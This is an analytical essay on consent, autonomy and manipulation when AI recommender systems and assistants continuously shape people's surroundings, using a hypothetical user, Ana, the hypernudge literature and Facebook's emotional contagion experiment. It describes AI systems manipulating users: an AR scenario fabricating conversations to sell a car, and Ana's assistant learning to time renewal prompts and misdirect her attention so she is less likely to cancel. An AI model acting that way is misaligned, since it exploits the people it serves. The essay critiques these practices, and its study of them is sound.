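# Consent, autonomy and harm when AI systems continuously shape people's surroundings

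## How continuous influence differs from a single attempt to persuade

Continuous influence repeatedly adjusts a person's surroundings in response to what that person does. Recommender systems, which select and rank what a user sees, usually by predicting the user's response, do this whenever someone opens a news feed or a video app. AI assistants that read a person's messages and offer suggestions do it too, and wearable devices could extend it to streets and shops. Most thinking about when one person may influence another concerns smaller, separate acts, such as a speech, an advertisement, a threat or a lie. Each of these begins and ends, so a critic can identify it and ask whether it was fair. That is much harder to do with a ranking that shifts a little every day for years, and people disagree about whether this makes the ranking worse than an ordinary sales pitch or just harder to describe.

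### The basic terms

Rational persuasion gives people reasons or evidence and lets them judge for themselves. Someone who shows a friend the surveyor's report on the roof to warn her off a flat is persuading rationally. Coercion uses force or threats to leave a person no acceptable alternative, as a mugger does. Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think wrongs its target, such as playing on a relative's guilt to get a loan. Its exact definition is disputed.

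The setting of a choice can influence it through choice architecture, which is the selection, order and presentation of the options. Menus and tax forms both have a choice architecture, whether or not anybody gave it much thought. A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the term famous in 2008, with the example of a cafeteria that puts fruit in front of chocolate cake. They added that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid, as it is here, since a customer who wants cake can reach past the fruit.

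Judging this influence requires the concepts of consent, autonomy and harm. Consent makes permissible what would otherwise wrong a person, as when a patient agrees to a surgeon's incision. The idea of autonomy explains why it matters that people run their own lives for their own reasons, even when someone else might run them better. Harm leaves a person worse off, which gives that person grounds to complain and others grounds to intervene.

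### From a speed hump to a closed loop

In *'Hypernudge'*, the legal scholar Yeung (2017) compared two ways of steering a driver. A speed hump slows most cars, but a driver willing to accept the jolt, and perhaps some damage, can cross it at full speed. The hump has no further effect once the car has passed. A driver is equally free to ignore Google Maps, but it then works out a new route from the car's new position and live traffic data, and gives another instruction. A hump also treats every vehicle alike, including an ambulance that ought to get through. Yeung coined the word *hypernudge* for nudging that, like Google Maps, is personalised and continuously updated from data about the person and the population.

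The term "hypernudge" draws on regulatory theory, which holds that any system of control has to gather information, set a standard and change behaviour. Engineers fix a speed hump's standard when they build it, whereas a hypernudge repeats the whole cycle continuously. Yeung describes it as reconfiguring a person's choices in three directions. First, the system refines the options in response to the person's own behaviour and circumstances, as when a driver misses a turning and the navigation system changes the route. Second, it sends data back to the choice architect, the designer of the options, who can store the record of the journey and use it for other purposes. Third, it adjusts the options according to what the whole population is doing, so a traffic jam three miles ahead changes the instruction at the next junction.

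A hypernudge leaves the decision to the person but influences it by making some options more prominent. Someone searching the web, for example, can read any of several hundred thousand results, but in practice opens only those on the first page or two. Software that makes the decision itself, as some automated lending does, falls on the coercive side of Yeung's classification.

*Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) shows that personalisation can't be what separates continuous influence from the cafeteria. It gives the example of an American study by Page, Castleman and Meyer, in which school students received text messages about their applications for financial aid, telling them to start or finish depending on how far they had got. The messages were personal, but they required only a texting system and a short script. Google Maps differs in how fast it changes and in how many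 things it responds to. Speed matters because each adjustment produces a reaction to learn from, and the more reactions a system has, the better it predicts the next one.

Mills therefore defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. On this reading, each instruction from Google Maps is an ordinary nudge, and only the system as a whole is a hypernudge. The system has a property that its individual nudges lack. As Mills puts it, "Hypernudges follow." A speed hump does not follow a car down the road, and someone who declines to register as an organ donor on a driving-licence form is not then asked to donate only their kidneys. A hypernudging system keeps prompting the person in altered form until they either accept what it steers them towards or abandon the system.

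This puts some strain on the word *nudge*. If a nudge has to be easy and cheap to avoid, every piece of a hypernudge may pass the test while the whole fails it, because avoiding the whole means giving up the service. Switching off a map costs little. Leaving Facebook or TikTok also means losing the company of the people there. (The speed hump may fail the test too. Mills doubts that something capable of damaging a car is a nudge, and suggests that a sign asking drivers to slow down would be a cleaner case.)

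Susser, in *Invisible Influence*, imagines Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria with the counter arranged differently for every customer. This would be hard to manage in a building, but it is common on websites and apps, where the arrangement also changes for the same person from one visit to the next. This makes the steering harder to criticize. In the original cafeteria, everyone can see that the fruit is in front of the cake, so customers who dislike being steered can point to it and complain together. When the counter is different for everyone, each customer has seen only one arrangement and may not know that there are others.

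The most compact account of the mechanism comes from engineering. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, starts from the household thermostat, which measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heater on or off, and measures again. Put a person where the house was and the result is a closed loop with four steps:

1. The system exerts some influence on an individual user.
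2. It detects the user's reaction.
3. It adjusts its tactics in response.
4. It repeats the first three steps so as to achieve its objective as fully as it can.

Rosenberg's main illustration is a pair of glasses that blend computer-generated images into the wearer's view. While a customer who is thinking of buying a car looks away in a coffeehouse, the software adds a photorealistic couple chatting at the next table. When it detects from the customer's gaze and pupils that the customer is listening, it turns the couple's conversation to a car they have just bought. The customer's interest rises when the couple mention the engine, so they talk more about performance, and they drop the sound system when that interest fades. The customer has said nothing and does not know that the conversation was responding to their reactions. The same glasses could brighten the aisle with the more expensive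 products in a shop, or show a false barrier in front of something that a sponsor or a city does not want people to notice.

The coffeehouse is a thought experiment. Rosenberg bases the argument on what the hardware and the models make possible, and cites no trial of how well the technique would work. But a video app can run the same four-step loop without glasses when it plays a clip, records how long the user watches and picks the next clip. Mills cites a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation in which watch time alone accounted for most of the variation in what TikTok recommended, but warns that the statistics may be rough.

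The same loop can also serve different people's purposes. A homeowner sets the thermostat, and a driver types in the destination. In the coffeehouse, a paying sponsor sets the objective and the customer never learns of it. The steps are identical in all three cases, which is one reason to doubt that we can judge continuous influence by its mechanism alone.

### Ana's assistant

Suppose Ana has used an AI assistant for a year. It ranks her news and videos, drafts her replies, suggests purchases and times her reminders. On the first day she accepted the terms, connected her email and calendar, and left personalisation on.

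An AI assistant adjusts to a woman's behaviour, usually by only a little each day. She skips a report on the city budget and watches a video about restoring old furniture to the end, and the next morning's feed has a little less city news and a little more about furniture. She ignores a reminder at six o'clock to ring her brother but acts on one at nine, so the reminders move to nine. She cuts the long opening from a draft reply, and later drafts are shorter. Twice she buys a tool that the assistant suggests late in the evening, and more suggestions start to arrive at that time. By the end of the year she follows local politics less, writes more briefly to her friends, spends somewhat more, and has a workshop in the spare room that she is very fond of. She says she likes the assistant, which has never lied to her, threatened her or refused to show her anything she asked for.

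Most of this assistant already exists, though in late 2026 people tend to get its parts from separate products. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok have ranked posts and videos for years. The other parts have arrived quickly. In September 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* announced a feature that chose what to show users without waiting for a question and remembered their feedback. A year later the large companies were selling whole assistants that worked this way. The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) said that the era of personal AI agents "may at last have arrived".

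The closest product to Ana's is probably Muse, which Meta (2026) introduced in the United States in September. Muse remembers details that users mention once, makes suggestions unprompted, and can send email, book travel and buy things. It asks before sending or buying anything, keeps a log that the user can inspect, and forgets things on request. Meta also states that Muse does not share conversations with the company's advertising systems. That removes one obvious motive for steering Ana's purchases, but Meta may have another. According to a Ukrainian report on its earnings call (Сизов, 2026), the company intends to keep Muse free for most people and take a percentage of what they buy through it.

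People have taken up Muse quickly. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada after a month and a half, and Сизов reports that about a quarter of the people who set Muse up use it every day. An earlier count is more relevant here. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported from internal data that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, while more than 4 million used it in some way. If those figures are right, about a million people a week were using the assistant without asking it for anything.

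OpenAI's equivalent is a family of assistants called dots. The Japanese version of the launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes them as learning continuously from feedback, picking up a user's preferences and way of thinking as the two work together, and connecting to more than 4,000 apps. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide could have one. Google's Gemini has developed similarly. Giret (2026), in *Google Gemini Can Now Call Businesses and Complete Purchases on Users’ Behalf*, reported in November that it could phone shops and make purchases for American users.

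In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026), who has used both Muse and dots, says they watch the user's inbox, calendar and to-do list and work out what to nudge the user about. Siegler admires them and thinks their unprompted messages will make this generation of assistants succeed where Siri and Alexa disappointed, because many people try one task and then can't think of another. But users would leave if they got too many messages, or messages that seemed to draw on too much knowledge about them. A company therefore has commercial reasons to nudge users and to keep the nudging comfortable, but these are not quite the same as a reason to nudge people towards what is good for them.

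### What one act of persuasion lacks

No single act explains how Ana changed over the year. If any one change to her feed had not been made, she would very likely still be where she is now. Someone at the company decided what the system should aim for and measure, but they decided this for all users without considering Ana's habits, and nobody there decided that she should restore furniture or lose interest in the city budget. Accusations of wrongful influence normally name something that somebody did to someone, and here it is hard to identify what was done.

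The influence also adapts to Ana. An advertisement stays the same if it doesn't interest her, whereas a closed-loop system uses her lack of interest to adjust what it does next. Good salespeople also adapt within a conversation, but Rosenberg points out that a platform can keep a record of which tactics work on each user and apply it through any number of voices and characters. The user may believe that these are unrelated and learns nothing lasting about any of them. Such systems can also influence far more people at once. Yeung observes that a speed hump acts on one or two vehicles at a time, while one change to Facebook's software can act on millions of people simultaneously.

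Continuous influence can also span many parts of a person's life. Susser lists shopping, eating out, looking for work, looking for a partner, work and politics among the areas where people now make choices through software of this kind. A system can use what it learns in one area to influence choices in another. Susser takes an example from a study of health apps by Sax and colleagues. When the Garmin Connect app detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed a graph of the decline beside "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Ana's assistant can draw on her correspondence, diary and purchases.

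Influence that continues for long enough can also affect the preferences and habits a person brings to later choices. Susser takes a small, well-documented example from Calo and Rosenblat. Uber's app used to show drivers a coloured map with exact figures for the extra pay on offer in busy areas. In October 2015 the company removed the figures and kept the colours. Drivers who had learned that red meant more money still had a reason to head for the red areas, though the map no longer told them how much extra they would get or guaranteed that they would get it. The new map relied on a habit drivers had learned from the old one. This example shows an effect on expectations, but it doesn't show that such systems change what people value. Writers on hypernudges mostly raise that larger effect as a possibility. Mills mentions an argument by Smith and Villiers-Botha that children need protection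 because their preferences are still developing. If the assistant is partly responsible for Ana's fondness for her workshop, asking her whether she likes the results will not be a neutral test of them.

Finally, Ana can find out very little about what she would otherwise have seen. Someone who hears a speech can go and hear the other side. But by one estimate from the 2010s, which Mills repeats, Facebook picked about 300 of roughly 1,500 posts a day for a typical user, who had no list of the other 1,200. The user also couldn't easily work out why those posts were picked, because the selection depended on up to 100,000 variables, according to the engineer in charge of the feed in 2013. Familiarity makes the selection even harder to notice. Susser borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's point that a carpenter attends to the nail and stops noticing the hammer, and applies it to phones: people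 who are used to a feed pay attention to the news and stop noticing the feed.

The missing comparison is a problem for theory too. Roughly speaking, Mills measures interference with a person's will against what the person would have done if nobody had tried to influence them. That works for the speed hump because we can easily picture the same road without one. Ana's year without influence is much harder to picture, because her news has to come in some order and a reminder has to arrive at some time or not at all.

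Ana's case raises three questions. Did she consent to all this when she accepted the terms on the first day, before anyone could have told her what the system would learn about her? Yeung doubts that notice and consent can settle this. Are her choices still her own if the assistant helped form the habits and tastes behind them? And is she worse off than she would have been without the assistant, given her workshop, her shorter letters and her fading interest in the city budget?

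## The view that consent makes continuous influence acceptable

People often arrange for others to influence them. A man hires a trainer to keep him running when he would rather stop. A smoker gives her cigarettes to a friend and tells the friend not to return them that evening, even if she asks. Both would resent the same pressure from a stranger, but their agreement makes it a service or a favour. On the consent view, Ana's agreement likewise makes her assistant's influence acceptable. She is an adult who accepted the terms, connected her accounts and left personalisation on, and she can switch it off at any time. If she prefers a system that learns her habits to one that waits for instructions, other people have no right to overrule her just because they liked her better when she read the city news.

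Yeung rejects this conclusion but states the principle behind it clearly. Liberal societies respect people's choices about their own lives, even unwise ones, because the choices are theirs. If a company discloses the techniques it uses to keep people logged in, and they agree, liberal theory gives no grounds to object. The legal scholar Solove (2012), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, accepted that consent to the use of personal data often means little, but added that overruling people with paternalistic rules denies them a choice even more directly.

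Defenders of the consent view can also point to what Ana has done since she first clicked to agree. She has used the assistant every day for a year, has seen roughly what it does, and has kept it. Similarly, a gym client who comes back each week agrees again each time, and that counts for more than the form at reception. Critics therefore have to address Ana's continuing consent as well as her initial agreement.

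### Testing Ana's consent

The most developed account of consent comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid when a person who is capable of deciding gives it voluntarily and with adequate information. Research participants may also withdraw at any point. People always consent to something under a particular description, so the wording matters. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran et al., 2025), a paper on consent to social robots, gives the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ.

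Agreement must also meet a higher standard than refusal. Doctors may not force surgery on a capable adult who refuses it, even if the refusal is based on a simple factual mistake. But if the patient agreed because of the same mistake, the surgeon would not have proper permission. So we can think that a company must always respect Ana's "no" and still ask whether her "yes" met the higher standard.

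Ana's capacity to consent on the first day is not in doubt, but it may vary after that. Berzuk and colleagues cite an argument by DiPaola and Calo that the law treats vulnerability as a fixed status, which a person either has or lacks, but that it actually changes with circumstances and a designer can increase it. Ana's assistant now suggests tools late in the evening because that is when she bought them. Still, adults don't lose their capacity to consent when they are tired, and shops don't have to take back purchases just because customers made them late at night.

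The requirement that consent be informed is harder to meet. The law has used three standards for what a doctor must disclose. The professional standard requires whatever doctors in the field usually mention, and Ana's terms of service would probably meet the equivalent standard for software. The reasonable person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. A reasonable user would surely want to know the system's goal, and that many small adjustments might change her habits. The individual standard requires whatever the particular patient would want to know, given her values. A year ago Ana followed local politics, so she would have wanted a warning that the assistant might draw her attention away from it.

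Nobody at the company could have given Ana that warning, because nobody knew. A defender can fairly point out that volunteers for an early drug trial give valid consent before all the side effects are known. But those volunteers know that they have joined a trial and that the drug may have unexpected effects, whereas Ana thought she was getting a calendar that learned.

Ana's consent looks voluntary, since no one forced her. She did face a contract of adhesion, which a customer can accept or reject but not negotiate. Most contracts with large companies are like this, and Berzuk and colleagues note that courts seldom interfere with them. This mattered little on the first day, since Ana had managed without an assistant until then and could have gone on doing so. She also seems able to withdraw her consent, at least formally. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?*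 that European data protection law requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it.

### Consent to influence that one will not notice

Ana could hardly approve every change to her feed, because an assistant that announced each one would be unbearable, and some changes might stop working once she knew about them. Consent can therefore justify this kind of influence only if it is second-order consent, which is consent to being influenced in ways one will not notice at the time. Yeung, drawing on the bioethicist David Wendler, holds that agreeing to share personal data is not second-order consent, because people have a right over their information and a separate right not to be deceived, and they can give up the first without giving up the second.

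Yeung imagines a series of notices to test what a company would have to disclose. In one, a cafeteria manager puts up a sign saying that many customers want to eat healthily but find it hard to do so, and that staff have therefore displayed the healthier food more prominently to make customers more likely to choose it. Yeung thinks this may remove the objection to the nudge, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere. The sign may also make the nudge less effective, since such techniques, as the philosopher Luc Bovens put it, "work best in the dark".

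Yeung considers two notices that Facebook might give users if it used its news feed to steer votes in an election, which the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls digital gerrymandering. In the first, Facebook tells users that an algorithm selects their posts in ways meant to "foster Facebook's success as a commercial enterprise". This is true but does not authorise the steering, because nobody could work out from it that Facebook would try to influence their vote. In the second, Facebook tells users that it designed the algorithm to encourage them to favour the candidates it favours. Users who dislike this can leave, and Yeung allows that those who stay might count as having given second-order consent. Yeung still doubts that this would be enough in practice, since people don't read such notices and find the services hard to live without.

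The second notice is better because it states the direction of the influence. Ana's terms, like those of most products, are closer to the first. They state that the company uses her information to personalise and improve the service. If she instead told her assistant, "Get me to ring my brother more often, and don't tell me how you do it," she would not notice the individual nudges, but she would have chosen their purpose. That seems to be perfectly good consent, as good as any trainer gets. She has given no comparable consent to the late-evening tools.

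It is difficult to go much further than this with a closed-loop system. The system finds its tactics by trying them, so its designers can't list them in advance. The designers can specify its goals and what it may not do, so second-order consent will have to be consent to those goals and limits.

### Agreeing to something that keeps changing

The scope of consent is the range of later actions it permits. Pistilli and Trevelin discuss it mainly for cases where companies train generative AI on people's data. In one of their examples, an actor records her voice for a system that will narrate audiobooks. The finished model could also make that voice endorse a politician or give financial advice, and she agreed to neither. As systems develop and their products spread, the link between an authorisation and what people do under it weakens, which Pistilli and Trevelin call "consent decay".

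Much the same can happen to Ana without anyone misusing anything. Suppose that in the eighth month the company installs a more capable model and starts taking a commission on purchases. Her consent covers the new arrangement if she agreed to "a personalised assistant", but probably not if she agreed to what she had in mind when she clicked. The company can avoid this by describing the service more broadly at the outset, but the broader the description, the less she learns from it. Data protection law is meant to limit such breadth by requiring companies to state their purpose when they collect data. Yeung quotes Ryan Harkins, a Microsoft privacy lawyer, as saying that this requirement goes against the whole idea of Big Data, which is to collect more and more data in the hope of finding unexpected uses for it.

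A longer explanation may not help. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes a transparency paradox, in which a notice about complex data practices can't be both simple and faithful. A summary that anyone can follow leaves out the details that would show users what the practices mean for them, and those details would confuse even sophisticated readers. Continuous influence makes the paradox worse because a faithful notice would also need constant rewriting.

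The amount of reading is another problem. In 2008 McDonald and Cranor estimated that a person would need 244 hours a year, or about six working weeks, to read every privacy policy they encounter online. The figure is old and concerns websites rather than assistants. It also shows only that nobody can read all the policies, not that Ana couldn't read one.

Solove's argument about aggregation holds even if Ana reads every privacy policy. People make decisions about their data one at a time, but many harms arise when somebody combines pieces that were harmless separately, and nobody can tell in advance which pieces those will be. Giving an assistant access to her calendar seems sensible, and so does adding her email and then her receipts. Together they show when Ana has money, when she is lonely and what she buys when she is lonely. Replacing twenty apps with one assistant would spare her a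 lot of reading, but it would also put all her data in one place, where it is easiest to combine.

### The Facebook experiment

The best-known dispute over whether accepting terms of service counts as consent concerns a Facebook experiment. From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English, to find out whether emotions spread between users who only read each other's posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

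Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. Facebook hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative ones from another. Depending on the user, each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden on any one viewing. It might appear on the next viewing, and it was always visible on the friend's own page. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random. Two control groups were needed because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as much of the feed as hiding a tenth of the negative ones.

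The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts, which numbered more than 3 million and contained 122 million words. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what researchers conventionally call small. The researchers argued that even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

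In a more noticeable side result, users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words overall. The experiment counted words, so it measured what people wrote and only indirectly how they felt.

"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" states that no researcher read any posts, because software did the counting. It says the study was therefore consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". This answers a worry about researchers reading private posts, but critics were angry mainly because Facebook had changed what people saw in order to change what they felt.

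Facebook's policy was a weak basis for claiming consent to the experiment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, reports in *In re: Facebook (Psychological Study)* that the September 2011 policy did not mention research, testing or analysis. Facebook added those words in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Vincent (2014), in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*, reported the company's answer that businesses use customers' information to improve their services whether or not a policy contains the word "research".

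Academic researchers work to a stricter standard. Under the Common Rule, the American regulation on research with human subjects, participants must learn the study's purpose, expected duration and risks. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) concluded that clicking "Agree" on blanket terms does not meet those requirements. But the rule did not bind Facebook, a private company. Cornell University, where two of the study's authors had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), let the paper stand but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Yeung adds that Facebook probably had not thought of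 the experiment when users accepted the terms, so it could not have described it to them then. Facebook could still have told them just before the experiment began.

Several ethicists thought the outcry excessive. The philosopher Alex John London, who co-wrote a comment in *Nature* with four others on behalf of 27 more, gave a version of the consent view in Carnegie Mellon University's *Facebook Study Did Not Breach Research Ethics* (2014). He argued that Facebook didn't need explicit consent to change the ranking for some users, because the change was within what they could reasonably expect, though it would have been better to ask. The bioethicist Meyer (2015), writing with Christopher Chabris, blamed the reaction on an "A/B illusion", in which people object when a company compares two versions of something but not when it imposes one untested version on everybody. According to the passage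 Collins (2015) quotes in *Please experiment on us*, Facebook's original launch also had unknown effects on people's moods.

Meyer is right that the experiment was no stranger than the ordinary feed, but this gives the consent view only limited support. If users' consent didn't cover a week of altered rankings, it may not cover the rankings on other days, which also affect people and which Facebook also chooses for its own reasons. London and Yeung disagree about what users could reasonably have expected because they describe the event differently. Users surely expected Facebook to adjust its ranking, but not to test whether it could make them write more gloomily. Both descriptions are accurate, but the terms included neither, so it is hard to see which one users agreed to.

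Asking people about an experiment afterwards is a limited guide to whether they would have consented beforehand. For *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014) surveyed 3,539 online workers about several experiments. Those who had already heard about Facebook's experiment responded to it so differently from the rest that the researchers concentrated on the 2,102 who hadn't. The public anger of 2014 is therefore poor evidence of what users would have said in 2012, when the experiment ran.

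### When the influence reaches the decision to stay

Pistilli and Trevelin describe an "autonomy trap", in which people use their autonomy to consent to systems that later restrict it. For example, someone who shares her financial history may help a lender build the model that later classes her as a bad risk, which may limit where she can live or work. Someone who lets a social network collect her data helps it decide what other people see of her.

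As a general objection to consent, this argument applies too widely. Taking out a mortgage or having a child also restricts a person's later choices, and we don't usually say that either decision undermined itself. Pistilli and Trevelin would reply that people can't fully appreciate the restriction when they agree to continuous influence. That distinguishes it from taking out a mortgage, but not obviously from having a child.

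Continuous influence creates a narrower but more serious problem. Suppose Ana's assistant works partly to keep her as a customer. It finds that she often opens the settings page after reading her weekly summary of time spent, but does so less when the summary comes on Saturday morning, so it starts sending it then. It also finds that she is friendlier towards it after it reminds her of a friend's birthday, so it asks her to renew on the afternoon of a reminder. Nobody planned any of this. The system predicts whether she will cancel, as it predicts her other reactions, and learns to make cancelling less likely.

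Ana's daily return was the strongest evidence for the consent view. That evidence is much weaker if the system has been influencing her inclination to return, because her permission then depends partly on the influence it is supposed to permit. It still has some value, since people also keep an assistant because it is good, and a trainer who remembers clients' birthdays is not doing anything sinister. But a trainer sees a client for only a couple of hours a week and does not control when she reads her bank statement or hears about another gym.

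Relevant information and an explicit right to withdraw may not be enough for people to resist influence. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave people menial tasks and told them they could quit at any time. When someone tried to quit, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some participants explained that they hadn't expected the robot to be able to respond to anything new, so they seem to have given in to it while thinking of it as a limited machine. The experiment is only suggestive about something like a quiet change to the timing of a reminder, because the robot pressured people openly and was in the same room, which Berzuk and colleagues think gives a robot more influence than a character on a screen.

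Attachment may matter more than pressure. In 2023 the company behind Replika, an AI companion, ended its erotic conversations. According to Berzuk and colleagues, users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for those who had joined before the change. Those users had always been formally free to leave, but the product had made leaving far harder than it was when they joined.

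Berzuk and colleagues draw a comparison with bars. A bar makes money by selling drinks, and each drink makes the customer a worse judge of whether to have another. Courts have therefore held that the bar owes customers some protection, rather than leaving their safety entirely to them. The customer's consent to the first drink is valid, but it doesn't cover the rest of the evening.

### Leaving, and the people who never joined

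If Ana does leave, it is unclear how much she can undo. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the temporality problem, and focus mostly on traces left in the system. Once a company has trained a model on someone's data, removing the data's influence generally requires retraining the model, which is expensive. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning". One method splits the training data into parts so that engineers need to retrain only some of the model. Unlearning is still difficult for large models, and it doesn't remove material that has already spread.

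For Ana, the effects on her matter more than the records. Even if the company deletes every record of her, she will still have a workshop and a habit of writing short letters. Whether such effects outlast the influence is an empirical question, but even if they do, that alone would not invalidate her consent. Someone who leaves a drug trial keeps whatever effects the drug has already had, and we still think her right to leave is worth having. Withdrawal ends the permission for what comes next, but it can't make up for poor information at the start. We expect a doctor to explain more beforehand when a treatment's effects are permanent, and Ana received less explanation than most people get before having a tooth pulled.

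Her consent also doesn't cover other people. The assistant reads her friends' emails and drafts the replies they receive. She now calls her brother at nine because that is when the reminders work. None of them agreed to this. Most of these effects are trivial, and friends have always put up with each other's habits, but some effects on outsiders are more serious.

Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for one problem with consent, which is that the more people consent, the better the inferences become about those who don't. The American retailer Target wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant, so its analysts studied the purchases of the few who had signed up for its baby shower registry and looked for the same pattern in everyone else's. Customers who had disclosed nothing then received advertisements for baby products. A system that learns from Ana which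 evening prompts lead to a purchase will likewise use them on strangers, and improving Ana's own consent cannot solve that problem.

### What defenders of consent can reply

One reply is that the company should keep asking for consent. Every few months it could show Ana what has changed, including how much less city news she now reads, and ask whether to go on. This helps a lot with the scope of consent, and it eases the problem of information because the company can report effects that nobody could have predicted on the first day. But it does little about the disposition to stay if the same system words the question and chooses when to ask it. Somebody else would have to do both, or the company would have to keep the question out of the system's feedback loop.

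People could also consent to each kind of influence separately. Ana could then keep the reminders and refuse the evening shopping, which would answer the complaint about take-it-or-leave-it terms. Some products already work partly this way. Meta's Muse, for example, asks before it sends or buys anything. But asking permission is easiest for visible acts, such as purchases, and much of the influence on Ana comes from the order and timing of what she sees. More permissions also mean more separate decisions, and Solove traced the problem of aggregation to decisions made separately.

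Both replies require effort from people. Corren, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that regulators should take account of this "consent burden" just as they should the burden that regulation places on firms. Solove has since become more pessimistic, writing in *Murky Consent* that asking for express consent overwhelms people with requests from thousands of organisations and "cannot scale" (quoted in *Both approaches fail*, 2024).

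Delegation avoids some of that burden. In medicine, a proxy can already decide for patients who can't, or doctors can follow instructions the patients wrote earlier. Ana could let a consumer association negotiate her terms, and it could read the policies and look at all her agreements together, which she can't. If her delegate were another assistant that learned from her reactions, she would only have added a second loop. She could also leave instructions on the first day to tell her if she stops reading about local politics, and not to renew until she has answered. Like the smoker's arrangement with the friend, this protects her against a later change in her own inclinations. It is the most promising answer to the problem of the disposition to stay, but it only works for changes she thinks of in advance.

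Finally, defenders can accuse their critics of holding software to a standard that nobody applies elsewhere. People marry, emigrate and join religious orders without understanding what these choices will do to them, and sometimes their values change as a result. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* reports that some philosophers think consent is valid as long as the person had a fair opportunity to understand, whether or not they took it. Others think it is valid when people know they understand poorly but choose to go ahead. On either view, many agreements that the critics reject would be valid, including some made by clicking "I agree", but not those where the company never gave people the chance to learn what the system was for.

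Even the fair-opportunity view has a difficulty. Most people would say that a doctor who gave an excellent explanation, then notices that the patient has misunderstood a serious risk, should try again. Ana's company is in a similar position but has more information than the doctor, including a year of measurements showing how her reading and spending have changed, none of which she has seen.

Barocas and Nissenbaum also question whether the comparison with ordinary life accounts for safeguards other than consent. When a patient signs a consent form, other experts have already judged the treatment's risks reasonable, and there are some things no doctor may ask her to consent to. With personal data, consent has often been the only safeguard, so almost anything became permissible once a user clicked to agree. The trainer's client also signs a short form, which is enough partly because the trainer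 is still responsible for injuring her through carelessness, whatever she signed.

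## The view that hidden or careless influence is manipulation

Consent can also fail because of how someone obtained it. If a surgeon frightens a patient into signing a form, the signature does little to show valid consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree far less about which kinds of influence are manipulative. Ana's daily return to the assistant therefore counts for less as consent if the assistant manipulated her into it.

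In the encyclopedia's main example, a man called Irving has no honest reasons left to give Tonya for doing what he wants. He could exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, sulk, nag, or make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. Most people would call all of these manipulation, though it is not obvious what sulking and exaggerating have in common.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

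Some philosophers have said that manipulation bypasses reason. The clear case is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a message flashes past too quickly to see and makes the audience buy a Coke. Real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work that way. Irving does nothing like this, since Tonya thinks about her decision throughout. A looser version, on which any non-rational influence bypasses reason, is too broad. It would count anyone who dresses up for a job interview, or puts a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, as a manipulator.

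Ana also thinks before she acts. When the assistant suggests a chisel, she looks at the price and sometimes says no. Placing the city budget report too far down the feed for her to see comes closer to bypassing her reason, because she can't decide whether to read it. But a newspaper editor who puts the same report on page nine does this to every reader, and few of us would say the editor had bypassed anyone's reason.

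On the trickery account, manipulation is similar to deception but broader. The philosopher Robert Noggle wrote in 1996 that there are norms for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it rests on something that matters less to the choice at hand. Shakespeare's Iago, who convinces Othello that his faithful wife is betraying him, causes several of these failures at once, partly by leaving a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion from it. On this account, a company could not defend itself by saying that it only rearranged Ana's surroundings, because that can also be manipulation.

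As far as we know, the assistant has never given Ana a false belief. But if it learned to ask her to renew on the afternoon of a birthday reminder, it may still have tricked her by misdirecting her attention. She ought to be thinking about the price and how she has spent her year, but instead she is thinking about how considerate the assistant is. Trickery does not explain what might be wrong with her drift from city news to furniture, though, unless furniture is the wrong thing for her to attend to, and nobody at the company thinks it is.

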